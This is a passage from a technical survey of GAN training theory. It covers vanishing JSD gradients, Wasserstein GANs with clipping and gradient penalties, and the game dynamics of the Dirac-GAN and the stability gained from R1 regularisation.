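which is about $0.01M$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and tends to zero with $\varepsilon$. Under the minimax loss, the generator's gradient is either inaccurate, because $D$ is far from optimal, or close to nothing.

### Two parallel lines

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a two-dimensional example in which the generator has a single weight, $\theta$. The data are the points $(0, z)$ with $z$ uniform between 0 and 1, which form a vertical segment. The generator outputs $(\theta, z)$, a parallel segment at distance $|\theta|$. The JSD is 0 at $\theta = 0$ and $\log 2$ at every other $\theta$. The global minimum is therefore at the data distribution, as the 2014 theorem states, but the gradient is zero at every other $\theta$, so following it does not move the generator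 toward the data.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here every point has to move sideways by $|\theta|$, so the distance is $|\theta|$. Its slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at the solution, $\theta = 0$, so gradient descent brings the segments together from any starting point.

The example is consistent with the convexity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the generator's density could be changed directly, moving a tenth of the probability from the generator's segment to the data segment would lower the JSD from 0.693 to 0.526, and moving more would lower it further. But the generator can only slide its whole segment, and the JSD stays the same until it reaches the data segment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise notes that the JSD is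 a valid divergence but may be flat exactly where the generator needs a gradient to learn.

### Freezing the generator and retraining the discriminator

Arjovsky and Bottou tested whether gradient descent can find a near-perfect discriminator in practice, using DCGAN, a convolutional GAN design that was then standard. They trained it for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data), froze the generator at each stage, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero each time, even at 25 epochs, when the generator's samples were very good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates, which left little opportunity to memorise the training set. The gradient that the minimax loss passed to the frozen generator shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates.

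These results are strong evidence about what happens when the discriminator is optimal, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which the generator is updated after a few discriminator updates. The three generators had improved through ordinary alternating training, so their own discriminators must have given them useful gradients. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the 2014 explanation of why GANs work than against GANs themselves.

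### The non-saturating loss near the optimum

Arjovsky and Bottou also analysed the non-saturating loss, first for distributions that have densities and overlap. Let $p_0$ be the generator's current distribution, and let $D^*$ be the optimal discriminator for $p_0$, held fixed. The odds that $D^*$ assigns to a sample being real are $D^*/(1 - D^*) = p_{\text{data}}/p_0$.

1. Split the loss into two terms: $-\log D^* = \log(p_0/p_{\text{data}}) - \log(1 - D^*)$.
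2. Averaged over $p_g$, the first term is $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_g\|p_0)$. The second of these divergences is at its minimum, zero, when $p_g = p_0$, so it contributes nothing to the gradient there.
3. The average of $\log(1 - D^*)$ has the gradient of $2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, as in the minimax case, and it enters with a minus sign.

The generator's gradient is therefore that of $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}})$. The minus sign, which Arjovsky and Bottou considered an apparent fault, does no harm, because the KL term always outweighs it. Writing out the logarithms, with $m = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$ as before, gives

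$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}}) = 2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}),$$

which is zero only when the distributions are equal. In the two-image example, with $p_g = (0.9, 0.1)$, it is $0.368 - 0.203 = 0.165$. An optimal discriminator thus gives the non-saturating loss the same target as the minimax loss, provided that the distributions overlap.

Their other interpretation of the formula is better supported. This divergence heavily penalizes samples that look fake but only lightly penalizes missing variety. It is 0.262 for a generator that produces only image A, and so omits half of the data, but infinite for one that produces, however rarely, an image that never occurs in the data. They suggest this is why GANs make convincing samples but omit parts of the data.

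If the surfaces barely meet, the KL term is infinite and the formula is uninformative. For this case, Arjovsky and Bottou modelled an almost optimal discriminator as $D^*$ plus random noise, with independent noise in its slope. At a generated sample both $D^*$ and its slope are zero, so the gradient of $-\log D$ is one Gaussian noise term divided by another. This ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. An average of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, so larger batches do not help. The model is crude because the independence assumption is too strong, as they concede, and because Gaussian noise around zero would make $D$ negative half the time, where $\log D$ is undefined.

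The measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. As the new discriminator trained against the frozen DCGAN generators, the gradients of the non-saturating loss grew quickly and became noisier, except when the generator had already converged. Updates with these gradients made the samples notably worse.

Suppose the discriminator in the parallel-lines example has one adjustable number, $a$. With $\theta = 1$, its logit at horizontal position $x$ is $f(x) = a(½ - x)$, which puts the boundary halfway between the lines. Increasing $a$ always raises $V$, so training the discriminator keeps increasing $a$. The push on a generated sample is the slope of $f$ times $D$ under the minimax loss, and times $1 - D$ under the non-saturating loss. As $a$ increases, the push eventually shrinks toward zero under the minimax loss but grows without bound under the non-saturating loss.

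| Steepness $a$ | $D$ on the generated line | Minimax push | Non-saturating push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000008 | 40 |

Both losses push the generator towards the data, but the minimax push shrinks to zero while the non-saturating push grows until any fixed learning rate overshoots. A more flexible discriminator could give the generator no direction under either loss if its logit is flat around the generated samples.

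### Adding noise

The first remedy that Arjovsky and Bottou proposed was to add continuous noise to both real and generated samples before the discriminator receives them. The noise spreads each distribution over the whole space, so both have densities and the optimal discriminator has a smooth slope. They proved that

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) \le 2\sqrt{V_\epsilon} + 2C\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_\epsilon},$$

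where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the original distributions, $V_\epsilon$ is the variance of the noise, $\mathrm{JSD}_\epsilon$ is the divergence between the noisy distributions and $C$ is the diameter of a ball that contains them. Training lowers the second term, and gradually reducing the noise lowers the first.

The amount of noise has to suit the gap between the distributions. When the parallel lines are 1 apart, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 leaves the two distributions sharing less than a millionth of their probability, so the JSD is still practically flat. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) notes that more noise gives better gradients but makes the model learn a noisy distribution instead of the intended one.

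### The Wasserstein GAN

Arjovsky and colleagues instead replaced the JSD with the Wasserstein distance. They proved that if the generator's output changes continuously with its weights, so does this distance, and that under mild further conditions it has a gradient almost everywhere. Neither statement holds for the JSD. Computing the distance from its definition would mean searching over all ways of moving the probability, so they used an equivalent form,

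$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)],$$

where the maximum runs over all functions $f$ whose slope is nowhere greater than 1. The critic takes the role of $f$. On the parallel lines with $\theta = 1$, the best critic is $f(x) = -x$. It scores 0 on the data and $-1$ on the generated samples, and the difference is the distance, 1.

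The best critic has a slope of 1 along the path to the data and cannot become steeper or flatten out, so Arjovsky and colleagues concluded that it can and should be trained to its optimum. More critic training gives the generator a more reliable gradient, so an accurate discriminator no longer conflicts with a useful one. But their algorithm takes five critic steps per generator step, and they did not measure how close that brings the critic to its optimum. A critic that lags behind can also send the generator past the solution, and the account that treats training as a game starts from this problem.

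Their further claim, that an optimal critic makes mode collapse impossible because collapse comes from a generator exploiting a fixed discriminator, is too strong. In Barnett's example, the generator jumps back and forth between two images even though the discriminator is optimal in every cycle, and the same happens with a critic. Preventing collapse depends as much on small generator steps as on a well-trained critic.

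To limit the critic's slope, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each weight to between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ after every update. Clipping guarantees a maximum slope, but that maximum depends on the architecture, so the critic estimates the distance only up to an unknown factor. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to impose the constraint but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough.

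In their experiments on photographs of bedrooms, the critic's estimate of the distance fell as the samples improved, and the method produced samples even with two generator designs on which ordinary GANs were known to perform very poorly. For comparison, they estimated the JSD during standard GAN training and found that it often stayed near $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, even while a DCGAN generator's samples were getting better. This supports their claim that the JSD saturates on images, but it also shows that a generator can improve without lowering the JSD, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a flat JSD stops learning.

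In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) tested how weight clipping affects the critic. They trained clipped critics to their optimum on toy datasets, using real data plus Gaussian noise as the generated samples. The critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the data's shape. In 12-layer networks, the gradients either exploded or vanished from layer to layer at each of the three clipping thresholds tested.

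Their replacement is a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\| - 1)^2\big],$$

where $\lambda = 10$ and $\hat x$ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. They chose a slope of 1 as the target, instead of merely a limit, because the optimal critic has exactly that slope along the lines joining each generated sample to its destination. That result concerns optimally matched pairs, though, while the penalty uses random pairs, so it only approximates the constraint in the theory.

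To test how widely the method works, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random architectures and trained each with both the standard GAN loss and the penalised Wasserstein loss on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score, which measures image quality and variety, passed a threshold. At a threshold of 5, both methods succeeded on 42 architectures, only the Wasserstein version succeeded on 147, and neither succeeded on 11. No architecture succeeded with the standard GAN alone. They caution that they designed the set to demonstrate a regime in which their method works. Sample quality was comparable on architectures that suited both methods, so the gain was mainly in reliability.

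### A critic that does not measure the distance

The case for Wasserstein GANs assumes that the critic comes close to measuring the Wasserstein distance. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, checked this on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A linear program gives the exact distance between finite sets, which was 41.21 here. They then trained a critic with the gradient penalty for 300,000 updates in batches of 64, compared with at most about ten updates per generator update in normal training. The critic's estimate, divided by its steepest observed slope, was about a tenth of the true distance. On a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, the true distance was still 6.92 times the estimate at the end of training.

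Stanczuk and colleagues also trained a Wasserstein GAN with a method that accurately computes the distance between each real batch and generated batch. The better distance estimates led to worse images, with blurry faces. Small batches explain part of this. A batch of real faces was farther from another batch of real faces than from a batch containing only copies of the average face. A generator that minimises the distance between batches therefore does better by producing averages than realistic faces.

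Larger batches would not solve this in practice. "Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)" extrapolates that even for a simple Gaussian in 20 dimensions, reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. The paper also faults the Wasserstein distance itself, which compares images pixel by pixel and so rates the same face under different lighting as far apart. It concludes that Wasserstein GANs succeed because the critic fails to approximate the distance, and that much of the benefit comes from limiting the critic's slope, whatever the loss.

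The first half of that conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The blurry faces come from an accurate distance between batches. The distance between the distributions is a different quantity, and it is still zero only at $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. The 300,000-update test measured the critic's value, while the generator uses only its slope. But Stanczuk and colleagues do establish that a practical critic is far from the optimum the theory requires, so the theorems about the Wasserstein distance cannot by themselves explain why the method works.

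### The non-saturating GAN on the parallel lines

Fedus and colleagues responded to the original argument by running its thought experiment. They placed Gaussian data along a random line in a space of $d$ dimensions and used a generator of the same form, with one noise variable and an adjustable position and direction. The discriminator was a network with one hidden layer. Because the true distribution is known, they could score each result by the squared Fréchet distance between the true and generated Gaussians. Each run lasted 200,000 generator updates, with five discriminator updates for each generator update, and they averaged 1,000 runs from different random starts for each setting.

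The non-saturating GAN converged to the data line, even when the generator's line started parallel to it, where gradient descent on the JSD would make no progress. A more flexible generator with extra noise variables also learned the line, although mode collapse could occur from a poor start. As the number of dimensions grew with the learning rate fixed, the fit became worse than with the other methods.

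Fedus and colleagues attribute the success to the shape of the loss. When the discriminator is nearly flat, $-\log D$ amplifies its small remaining differences into a strong gradient, as in the last column of the table above. They add that for two well-separated Gaussians this gradient does not vanish even if the discriminator is optimal. That is correct, but Gaussians overlap everywhere, so the example doesn't show what happens for distributions on surfaces that never meet.

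Their result refutes the claim that a GAN cannot learn when the JSD is flat. It does not contradict the vanishing-gradient theorem, which concerns the minimax loss and a nearly optimal discriminator. Every run used the non-saturating loss, and nobody measured how close a small network came to $D^*$ after five updates, so the success could come from the loss, the imperfect discriminator, or both.

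The most direct evidence is a sweep over 1, 5, 10 and 100 discriminator updates per generator update. The non-saturating GAN's gradients did not vanish at five updates, but the model fitted the data worse at 100 updates than at 1, 5 or 10. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, a discriminator closer to its optimum should give a better result. The worse fit at 100 is what Arjovsky and Bottou would expect from a loss whose gradients grow large and noisy near the discriminator's optimum, but the sweep did not track the gradients, so it cannot confirm the cause.

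Adding a gradient penalty to the non-saturating GAN helped it cope better with many discriminator updates, although more updates did not always improve the fit. The penalty has no connection to the Wasserstein distance in this setting, so its benefit must come from its effect on the discriminator's slope, as Stanczuk and colleagues later argued. Fedus and colleagues found the same on three image datasets, where penalised non-saturating GANs with one discriminator update per generator update performed about as well as a penalised Wasserstein GAN with five. Cutting the Wasserstein GAN to one update made its samples worse on all three.

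## The argument that GAN training is a game and can circle its solution

In the arguments about the JSD and the Wasserstein distance, the discriminator measures how far the generator is from the data. In ordinary training, the discriminator keeps changing along with the generator, so the generator descends a slightly different loss at every step. A generator step lowers $V$ for the current discriminator, and the next discriminator step raises $V$ again. Nothing guarantees that the JSD, the Wasserstein distance or $V$ itself will be lower after both steps than before them.

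Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, therefore set divergences aside and studied how the weights of both networks move together.

### The update field and its eigenvalues

Let $\theta$ stand for the generator's weights and $\psi$ for the discriminator's. The two gradients give every setting of the weights a direction of motion, the update field:

$$v(\theta, \psi) = \begin{pmatrix} -\nabla_\theta V \\ \nabla_\psi V \end{pmatrix}$$

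With very small learning rates, the weights drift continuously along this field. They can rest only at an equilibrium, where both gradients are zero. Close to one, the velocity is approximately a fixed matrix times the displacement from the equilibrium. That matrix is the Jacobian $J$, which holds the derivative of each component of $v$ with respect to each weight:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -V_{\theta\theta} & -V_{\theta\psi} \\ V_{\psi\theta} & V_{\psi\psi} \end{pmatrix}$$

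The subscripts denote second derivatives. If $J$ has an eigenvalue $-a + ib$, part of the displacement shrinks as $e^{-at}$ while rotating at $b$ radians per unit of time.

- If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, training converges from any start close enough to the equilibrium. Complex eigenvalues make the path a spiral.
- If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, almost every small displacement grows.
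- If the largest real part is exactly zero, $J$ does not settle the matter. The weights may circle forever, or creep inwards or outwards.

A single network descending a fixed loss cannot circle in this way. The Jacobian of its update direction is minus the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. In a GAN, one network lowers the same $V$ that the other raises, so the off-diagonal blocks of the Jacobian have opposite signs, which produces the rotation. Any damping has to come from the diagonal blocks.

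Weak damping is a practical problem even when theory guarantees convergence. Mescheder and colleagues showed that simultaneous updates converge only if the learning rate is below $2a/(a^2 + b^2)$. With $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, the limit is about 0.02, and halving the error takes about 14,000 steps even at the best learning rate.

They trained two small networks on eight narrow Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. Over 20,000 simultaneous updates, the generator jumped from cluster to cluster and did not settle. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues of $J$ had real parts very close to zero. Their remedy, consensus optimisation, adds a penalty on the squared length of $v$ to both networks' losses, which lowers the real parts of the eigenvalues. With this penalty, the generator converged smoothly on the same problem. However, the penalty can also create new resting points that are not solutions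 of the game.

### Local stability when the supports match

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that a GAN can converge without any such penalty. They modeled both networks as training simultaneously in continuous time and did not assume that the discriminator ever reaches its optimum.

The result is not obvious because the 2014 proof relies on $V$ being convex in $p_g$, but $V$ can be concave in the generator's weights even when both networks are linear. If the discriminator's logit is $\psi x$ and the generator outputs $\theta z$, the term of $V$ for generated samples is an average of $-\log(1 + e^{\psi\theta z})$. This is concave in $\theta$, and minimising a concave function is hard in general. Also, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere at the solution, which gives every generator the same score, so the generator could move away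 without changing its score. Any stability must come from how the two networks respond to each other's updates.

The conditions use the function $\ell(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$, the logarithm of the probability with logit $t$. Its slope at zero is $\ell'(0) = ½$ and its curvature there is $\ell''(0) = -¼$. Nagarajan and Kolter assume four conditions.

1. The generator can produce the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator at the equilibrium gives logit 0 to all real data.
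2. The loss has a slope and bends downwards at zero: $\ell'(0) \ne 0$ and $\ell''(0) < 0$.
3. Moving the discriminator's weights in any direction either changes its output on the data to first order or leaves it an equilibrium discriminator. Moving the generator's weights either changes $p_g$ in a way that the discriminator's gradient registers to first order or leaves $p_g$ equal to $p_{\text{data}}$.
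4. Every generator near the solution has the same support as the data, meaning that it puts its probability in exactly the same region.

Under these conditions the weights converge exponentially fast from any start close enough to the equilibrium. The proof comes down to the shape of the Jacobian. With the discriminator's weights listed first,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -Q & P \\ -P^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

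The zero block appears because $V$ is the same for every generator when the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. $Q$ measures how fast $V$ falls as the discriminator moves away from that output, and $P$ measures how strongly a change in the generator affects the discriminator's gradient.

Let $u$ and $w$ be the discriminator and generator parts of a unit eigenvector. The contributions of $P$ and $-P^\top$ to the real part of the eigenvalue cancel, so the real part is $-u^* Q u$, where $u^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $u$. This is negative if $Q$ is positive definite and $u$ is not zero. If $u$ were zero, the first row of the eigenvalue equation would give $Pw = 0$, and condition 3 would then give $w = 0$, but an eigenvector cannot be zero. Directions that lead from one equilibrium to an equivalent one need separate treatment, but they do not prevent convergence.

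All the damping therefore acts on the discriminator and affects the generator only through the coupling between them. The non-saturating loss has the same Jacobian at the equilibrium, so the theorem also applies to it.

In one of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, convergence depends on the loss. The data are uniform between $-1$ and 1, the generator multiplies uniform noise by a weight $\theta$, and the discriminator's logit is $\psi x^2$. For the standard loss, the Jacobian at the solution, $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$, has eigenvalues of $-0.05 \pm 0.33i$, so the weights spiral inward and each turn leaves about 39% of the error. For the Wasserstein loss, where $\ell(t) = t$ has no curvature, the eigenvalues are $\pm 0.67i$, and the weights orbit the solution. Nagarajan and Kolter confirmed both behaviours by plotting the update field. They also proposed adding a generator penalty on the squared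 length of the discriminator's gradient, and proved that it makes both versions locally stable.

They acknowledge that the first assumption is strong. Their alternative version does not require the generator to match the data distribution, but it does require that the discriminator be linear in its weights and unable to tell the two distributions apart. Training can then converge to a wrong distribution.

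### The Dirac-GAN

The fourth condition fails when the data lie on a thin surface, because a generator that is slightly off puts its samples beside the surface. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin built a minimal example of this case for *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* and called it the Dirac-GAN. All the data sit at the single point 0. The generator always outputs its one weight, $\theta$, and the discriminator's logit at $x$ is $\psi x$, a straight line through the origin. The value function is

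$$V = -\log 2 - \log\big(1 + e^{\psi\theta}\big),$$

and the weights move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi\, D(\theta), \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta\, D(\theta), \qquad D(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi\theta}}.$$

The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where $D = ½$. The Jacobian there has zeros on its diagonal and $½$ and $-½$ off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are purely imaginary, $\pm ½i$.

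The nonlinear terms do not make training converge in this game either. Multiplying the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\psi$ and adding them gives zero, so $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ never changes. Training therefore circles the solution at its starting distance, however small that distance is.

Suppose training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. The discriminator lowers its logit on the right, where the generated samples are, so $\psi$ becomes negative and pushes the generator left. When the generator reaches 0, its distribution matches the data exactly. But $\psi$ is then $-1$, the steepest slope in the cycle, so the generator keeps moving left, past the solution. With the generated samples now on the left, the discriminator starts to raise its slope, but the slope does not change sign until the generator reaches $-1$. The same thing then happens in the other direction.

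Training makes no progress, and neither $V$ nor the JSD shows any. In each lap, $V$ twice rises to $-1.17$, falls to $-1.67$ and returns to $-1.39$. The JSD is $\log 2$ except at the two instants when the generator passes through 0.

The non-saturating loss changes the first equation to $d\theta/dt = \psi\,(1 - D(\theta))$. The eigenvalues stay at $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}i$, but the nonlinear terms pull the weights inwards, and Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin proved that the continuous system converges. Convergence is extremely slow. The distance from the solution eventually falls as $\sqrt{8/t}$, so reaching 0.01 takes about 80,000 units of time, or more than 6,000 laps. Simultaneous updates with a finite step size lose even this inward drift near the solution.

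The Dirac-GAN remains a standard test. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026), which applies control theory to adversarial training, reports that the unmodified game cycles there, while its controlled version spirals in to the solution.

### An optimal critic does not circle

In the Wasserstein version of the same game, the critic is $f(x) = \psi x$ with $|\psi| \le 1$, and its objective is $f(0) - f(\theta) = -\psi\theta$. If the critic is trained to its optimum before each generator step, then $\psi = -1$ when $\theta$ is positive and $\psi = 1$ when $\theta$ is negative. Each generator step then moves $\theta$ towards 0 by exactly the learning rate $h$. From $\theta = 1$ with $h = 0.3$, $\theta$ goes to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and $-0.2$, and then alternates between 0.1 and $-0.2$. It stays within $h$ of the solution, so a small enough learning rate would bring it as close as desired.

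This is what Arjovsky and colleagues promised, but it requires the critic to jump from one extreme to the other each time $\theta$ changes sign. A critic that takes a fixed number of gradient steps per generator step can't do that. Near the solution $\theta$ is small, so the critic's gradient is small and $\psi$ changes slowly. Once $|\psi|$ is below 1, the slope limit has no effect and the updates rotate the weights just as in the undamped game. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin used this to prove that a Wasserstein GAN with a fixed learning rate and finitely many critic steps generally does not converge to the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN. They add that keeping the critic exactly optimal might restore convergence.

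The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues doesn't solve the problem, because it pushes the critic's slope towards 1 and the slope at the solution has to be 0. No matter how close $\theta$ and $\psi$ get to zero, the penalty moves $\psi$ away from zero by a fixed amount at every step.

### The two-point game spirals in

In the earlier example with two images, A and B, the data contain each half of the time. Let the generator produce A with probability $p$, and let the discriminator choose its two values $D_A$ and $D_B$ freely. Both networks move at once by gradient steps on

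$$V = ½\log D_A + ½\log D_B + p\log(1 - D_A) + (1-p)\log(1 - D_B).$$

At the solution, $p$, $D_A$ and $D_B$ are all ½. Write $q = p - ½$ for the generator's error and $s = D_A - D_B$ for the discriminator's preference for A. Linearising the updates gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -4s - 4q, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 2s.$$

The eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^2 + 4\lambda + 8 = 0$, so they are $-2 \pm 2i$. The remaining direction, in which $D_A$ and $D_B$ rise or fall together, has eigenvalue $-4$. Training still overshoots slightly. In the linearised game, a generator that starts at $p = 0.6$ with $D_A = D_B = ½$ crosses ½, reaches 0.4957 and then moves back toward ½. A full rotation would shrink the error by a factor of more than 500.

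The discriminator is optimal only at isolated moments on this path, so a lagging discriminator is not enough to make training circle. This game differs from the Dirac-GAN in the term $-4s$, which comes from the curvature of $V$ in $D$. When the generator matches the data, a discriminator with a higher output for A than for B scores worse than one that outputs ½ for both, so its gradient moves it back towards ½. The generator here can only move probability between images that also occur in the data, so $V$ penalises every discriminator error that could push the generator in the wrong direction.

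In the Dirac-GAN, all samples are at 0 once the generator matches the data. The logit at 0 is 0 whatever the slope $\psi$, so $V$ equals $-\log 4$ for every $\psi$, and a nonzero slope does not lower the discriminator's objective. But that slope pushes the generator off the data, and $V$ depends on the slope only once the generator has moved. When the data lie on a surface in a higher-dimensional space, the same holds for the discriminator's slope perpendicular to the surface.

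Removing the curvature of the loss makes the game circle, just as removing the shared support does. With the Wasserstein loss and no limit on the critic's slope, the two-point game has eigenvalues $\pm 1.41i$ and circles, even though both distributions cover the same two images.

Damping also depends on how the networks represent their outputs. If the discriminator adjusts logits instead of probabilities, the eigenvalues in the two-point case become $-0.125 \pm 0.70i$, and about a third of the error remains after each full turn around the solution. Training still converges, but the oscillation becomes visible.

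Adding noise to the real and generated samples gives the Dirac-GAN the support it lacks. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the eigenvalues are

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{4} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^4}{16} - \frac{1}{4}}.$$

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed noise to give the generator a usable gradient, and here it also stops the circling. But with $\sigma = 0.1$ the real part of the eigenvalues is only $-0.0025$, and each lap reduces the error by about 3%. Data that technically fill the space but lie very close to a surface therefore satisfy the conditions of Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, yet training on them converges very slowly.

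### How an R1 penalty adds damping

Since $V$ does not penalise a wrong slope at the solution, a separate term can. The R1 penalty subtracts from the discriminator's objective

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2\big],$$

where $f$ is the logit and $\gamma$ sets the strength. R2 is the same average taken over generated samples. Both target a slope of 0, where the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues targets 1. In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$, and the discriminator's equation gains a friction term:

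$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta\, D(\theta) - \gamma\psi$$

The eigenvalues now satisfy $\lambda^2 + \gamma\lambda + ¼ = 0$, so

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}},$$

and every $\gamma$ above zero makes both real parts negative.

| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm 0.5i$ | circles |
| 0.2 | $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$ | spirals in |
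| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | converges without turning |
| 5 | $-0.05$ and $-4.95$ | converges without turning, but slowly |

Too strong a penalty slows training because it holds the discriminator's slope so close to 0 that the generator hardly moves.

The penalised Dirac-GAN in fact converges from everywhere, not just from nearby. Repeating the calculation that gave the circle now yields

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{\theta^2 + \psi^2}{2} = -\gamma\psi^2.$$

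The distance from the solution therefore never grows. It stops shrinking only when $\psi = 0$, and if $\theta$ is not yet 0, the discriminator's slope immediately becomes nonzero again.

Regularising the generator can also damp the circling. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) penalises the generator for departing from a running average of its own weights, and proves that any positive penalty strength gives the Dirac-GAN eigenvalues with negative real parts.

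### The local convergence theorem and its limits

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin extended the result from one weight per network to general GANs. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that with an R1 or R2 penalty and small enough learning rates, both simultaneous and alternating updates converge to the solution from any start close enough to it. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The theorem keeps the first three of Nagarajan and Kolter's conditions, with some changes. The generator must still be able to produce the data distribution, and the discriminator's logit must be 0 in a neighbourhood around the data, not only on the data. The loss must still have a slope and bend downwards at zero, though a variant of the proof covers the Wasserstein loss. The discriminator must still be able to detect when the generator departs from the data distribution in any way.

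With the penalty, the theorem no longer needs the fourth condition, that the supports match. The penalty adds a second damping term to the discriminator's block of the Jacobian. This term measures how much a change of weights alters the slope of the logit at the real data. A direction of weight change is now undamped only if it alters neither the logit nor its slope at the real data. The theorem's regularity assumptions ensure that all such directions lead to other equilibrium discriminators.

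The penalty is sufficient for local convergence but not always necessary. The Dirac-GAN circles partly because its discriminator is linear. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* also considers a quadratic discriminator, with logit $\psi_2 x - \psi_1 x^2$ (up to a change of sign). If $\psi_1$ is positive, the logit has a peak near the data that pulls the generator back. The eigenvalues then satisfy $\lambda^2 + \psi_1\lambda + ¼ = 0$, which is the equation for R1 with $\psi_1$ in place of $\gamma$.

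Training builds this peak by itself. The derivative of $V$ with respect to $\psi_1$ is $\theta^2 D(\theta)$, which is positive whenever the generator is off the data, so the oscillation creates its own damping. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin call such equilibria energy solutions. They warn that training at a fixed learning rate can become unstable if the peak is very sharp, and they do not know when such solutions exist for high-dimensional data.

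Their experiments on two-dimensional problems fit this milder reading. They trained six architectures on each of four data distributions for 50,000 iterations, with five methods: no penalty, R1, R2, and the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty at one and at five critic steps. They kept the best hyperparameters for each method and estimated the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution. R1 and R2 did about equally well and only slightly better than the other methods. The networks trained without a penalty had found energy solutions. So the Dirac-GAN proves that unpenalised training can circle forever, but not that it usually will with a flexible discriminator.

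### Kernel discriminators and wrong solutions

*Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) analyses a richer discriminator for which the eigenvalues can still be computed exactly. This discriminator is a kernel model that approximates a very wide neural network. It is a sum of smooth bumps of width $\sigma$ centred on real and generated points, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ limits its overall size. Instead of a generator network, the analysis uses a finite set of generated points, each with a fixed share of the probability, that move freely up the discriminator's slope. The real points are so far apart that their bumps do not overlap, so the neighbourhood of each real point is a separate game.

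Consider a real point with probability $r$ and one nearby generated point with probability $g$. The error decays at the rates

$$\lambda \quad\text{and}\quad m \pm \sqrt{m^2 - c}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\lambda + \frac{\mu g (r - g)}{\lambda\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad c = \frac{\mu g r}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the generator's learning rate divided by the discriminator's and time runs in units of the discriminator's learning rate. If $r = g$, then $m = \lambda/2$ and the formula has the same form as the one for R1, with the penalty $\lambda$ supplying all the damping.

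Widening the kernel can remove oscillation but slow convergence. With $r = 1$, $g = 0.8$ and $\lambda = \mu = 1$, a width of 1 gives the rates $0.58 \pm 0.68i$, so the point spirals in fairly fast. At a width of 3 the square root is real, so the point approaches without oscillating, but the slowest rate falls to 0.10. Below a certain width, narrowing the kernel further does not speed up convergence, because $\lambda$ becomes the slowest rate. In their simulations with one generated point that starts near its target, the predicted rates closely matched the observed ones at small learning rates.

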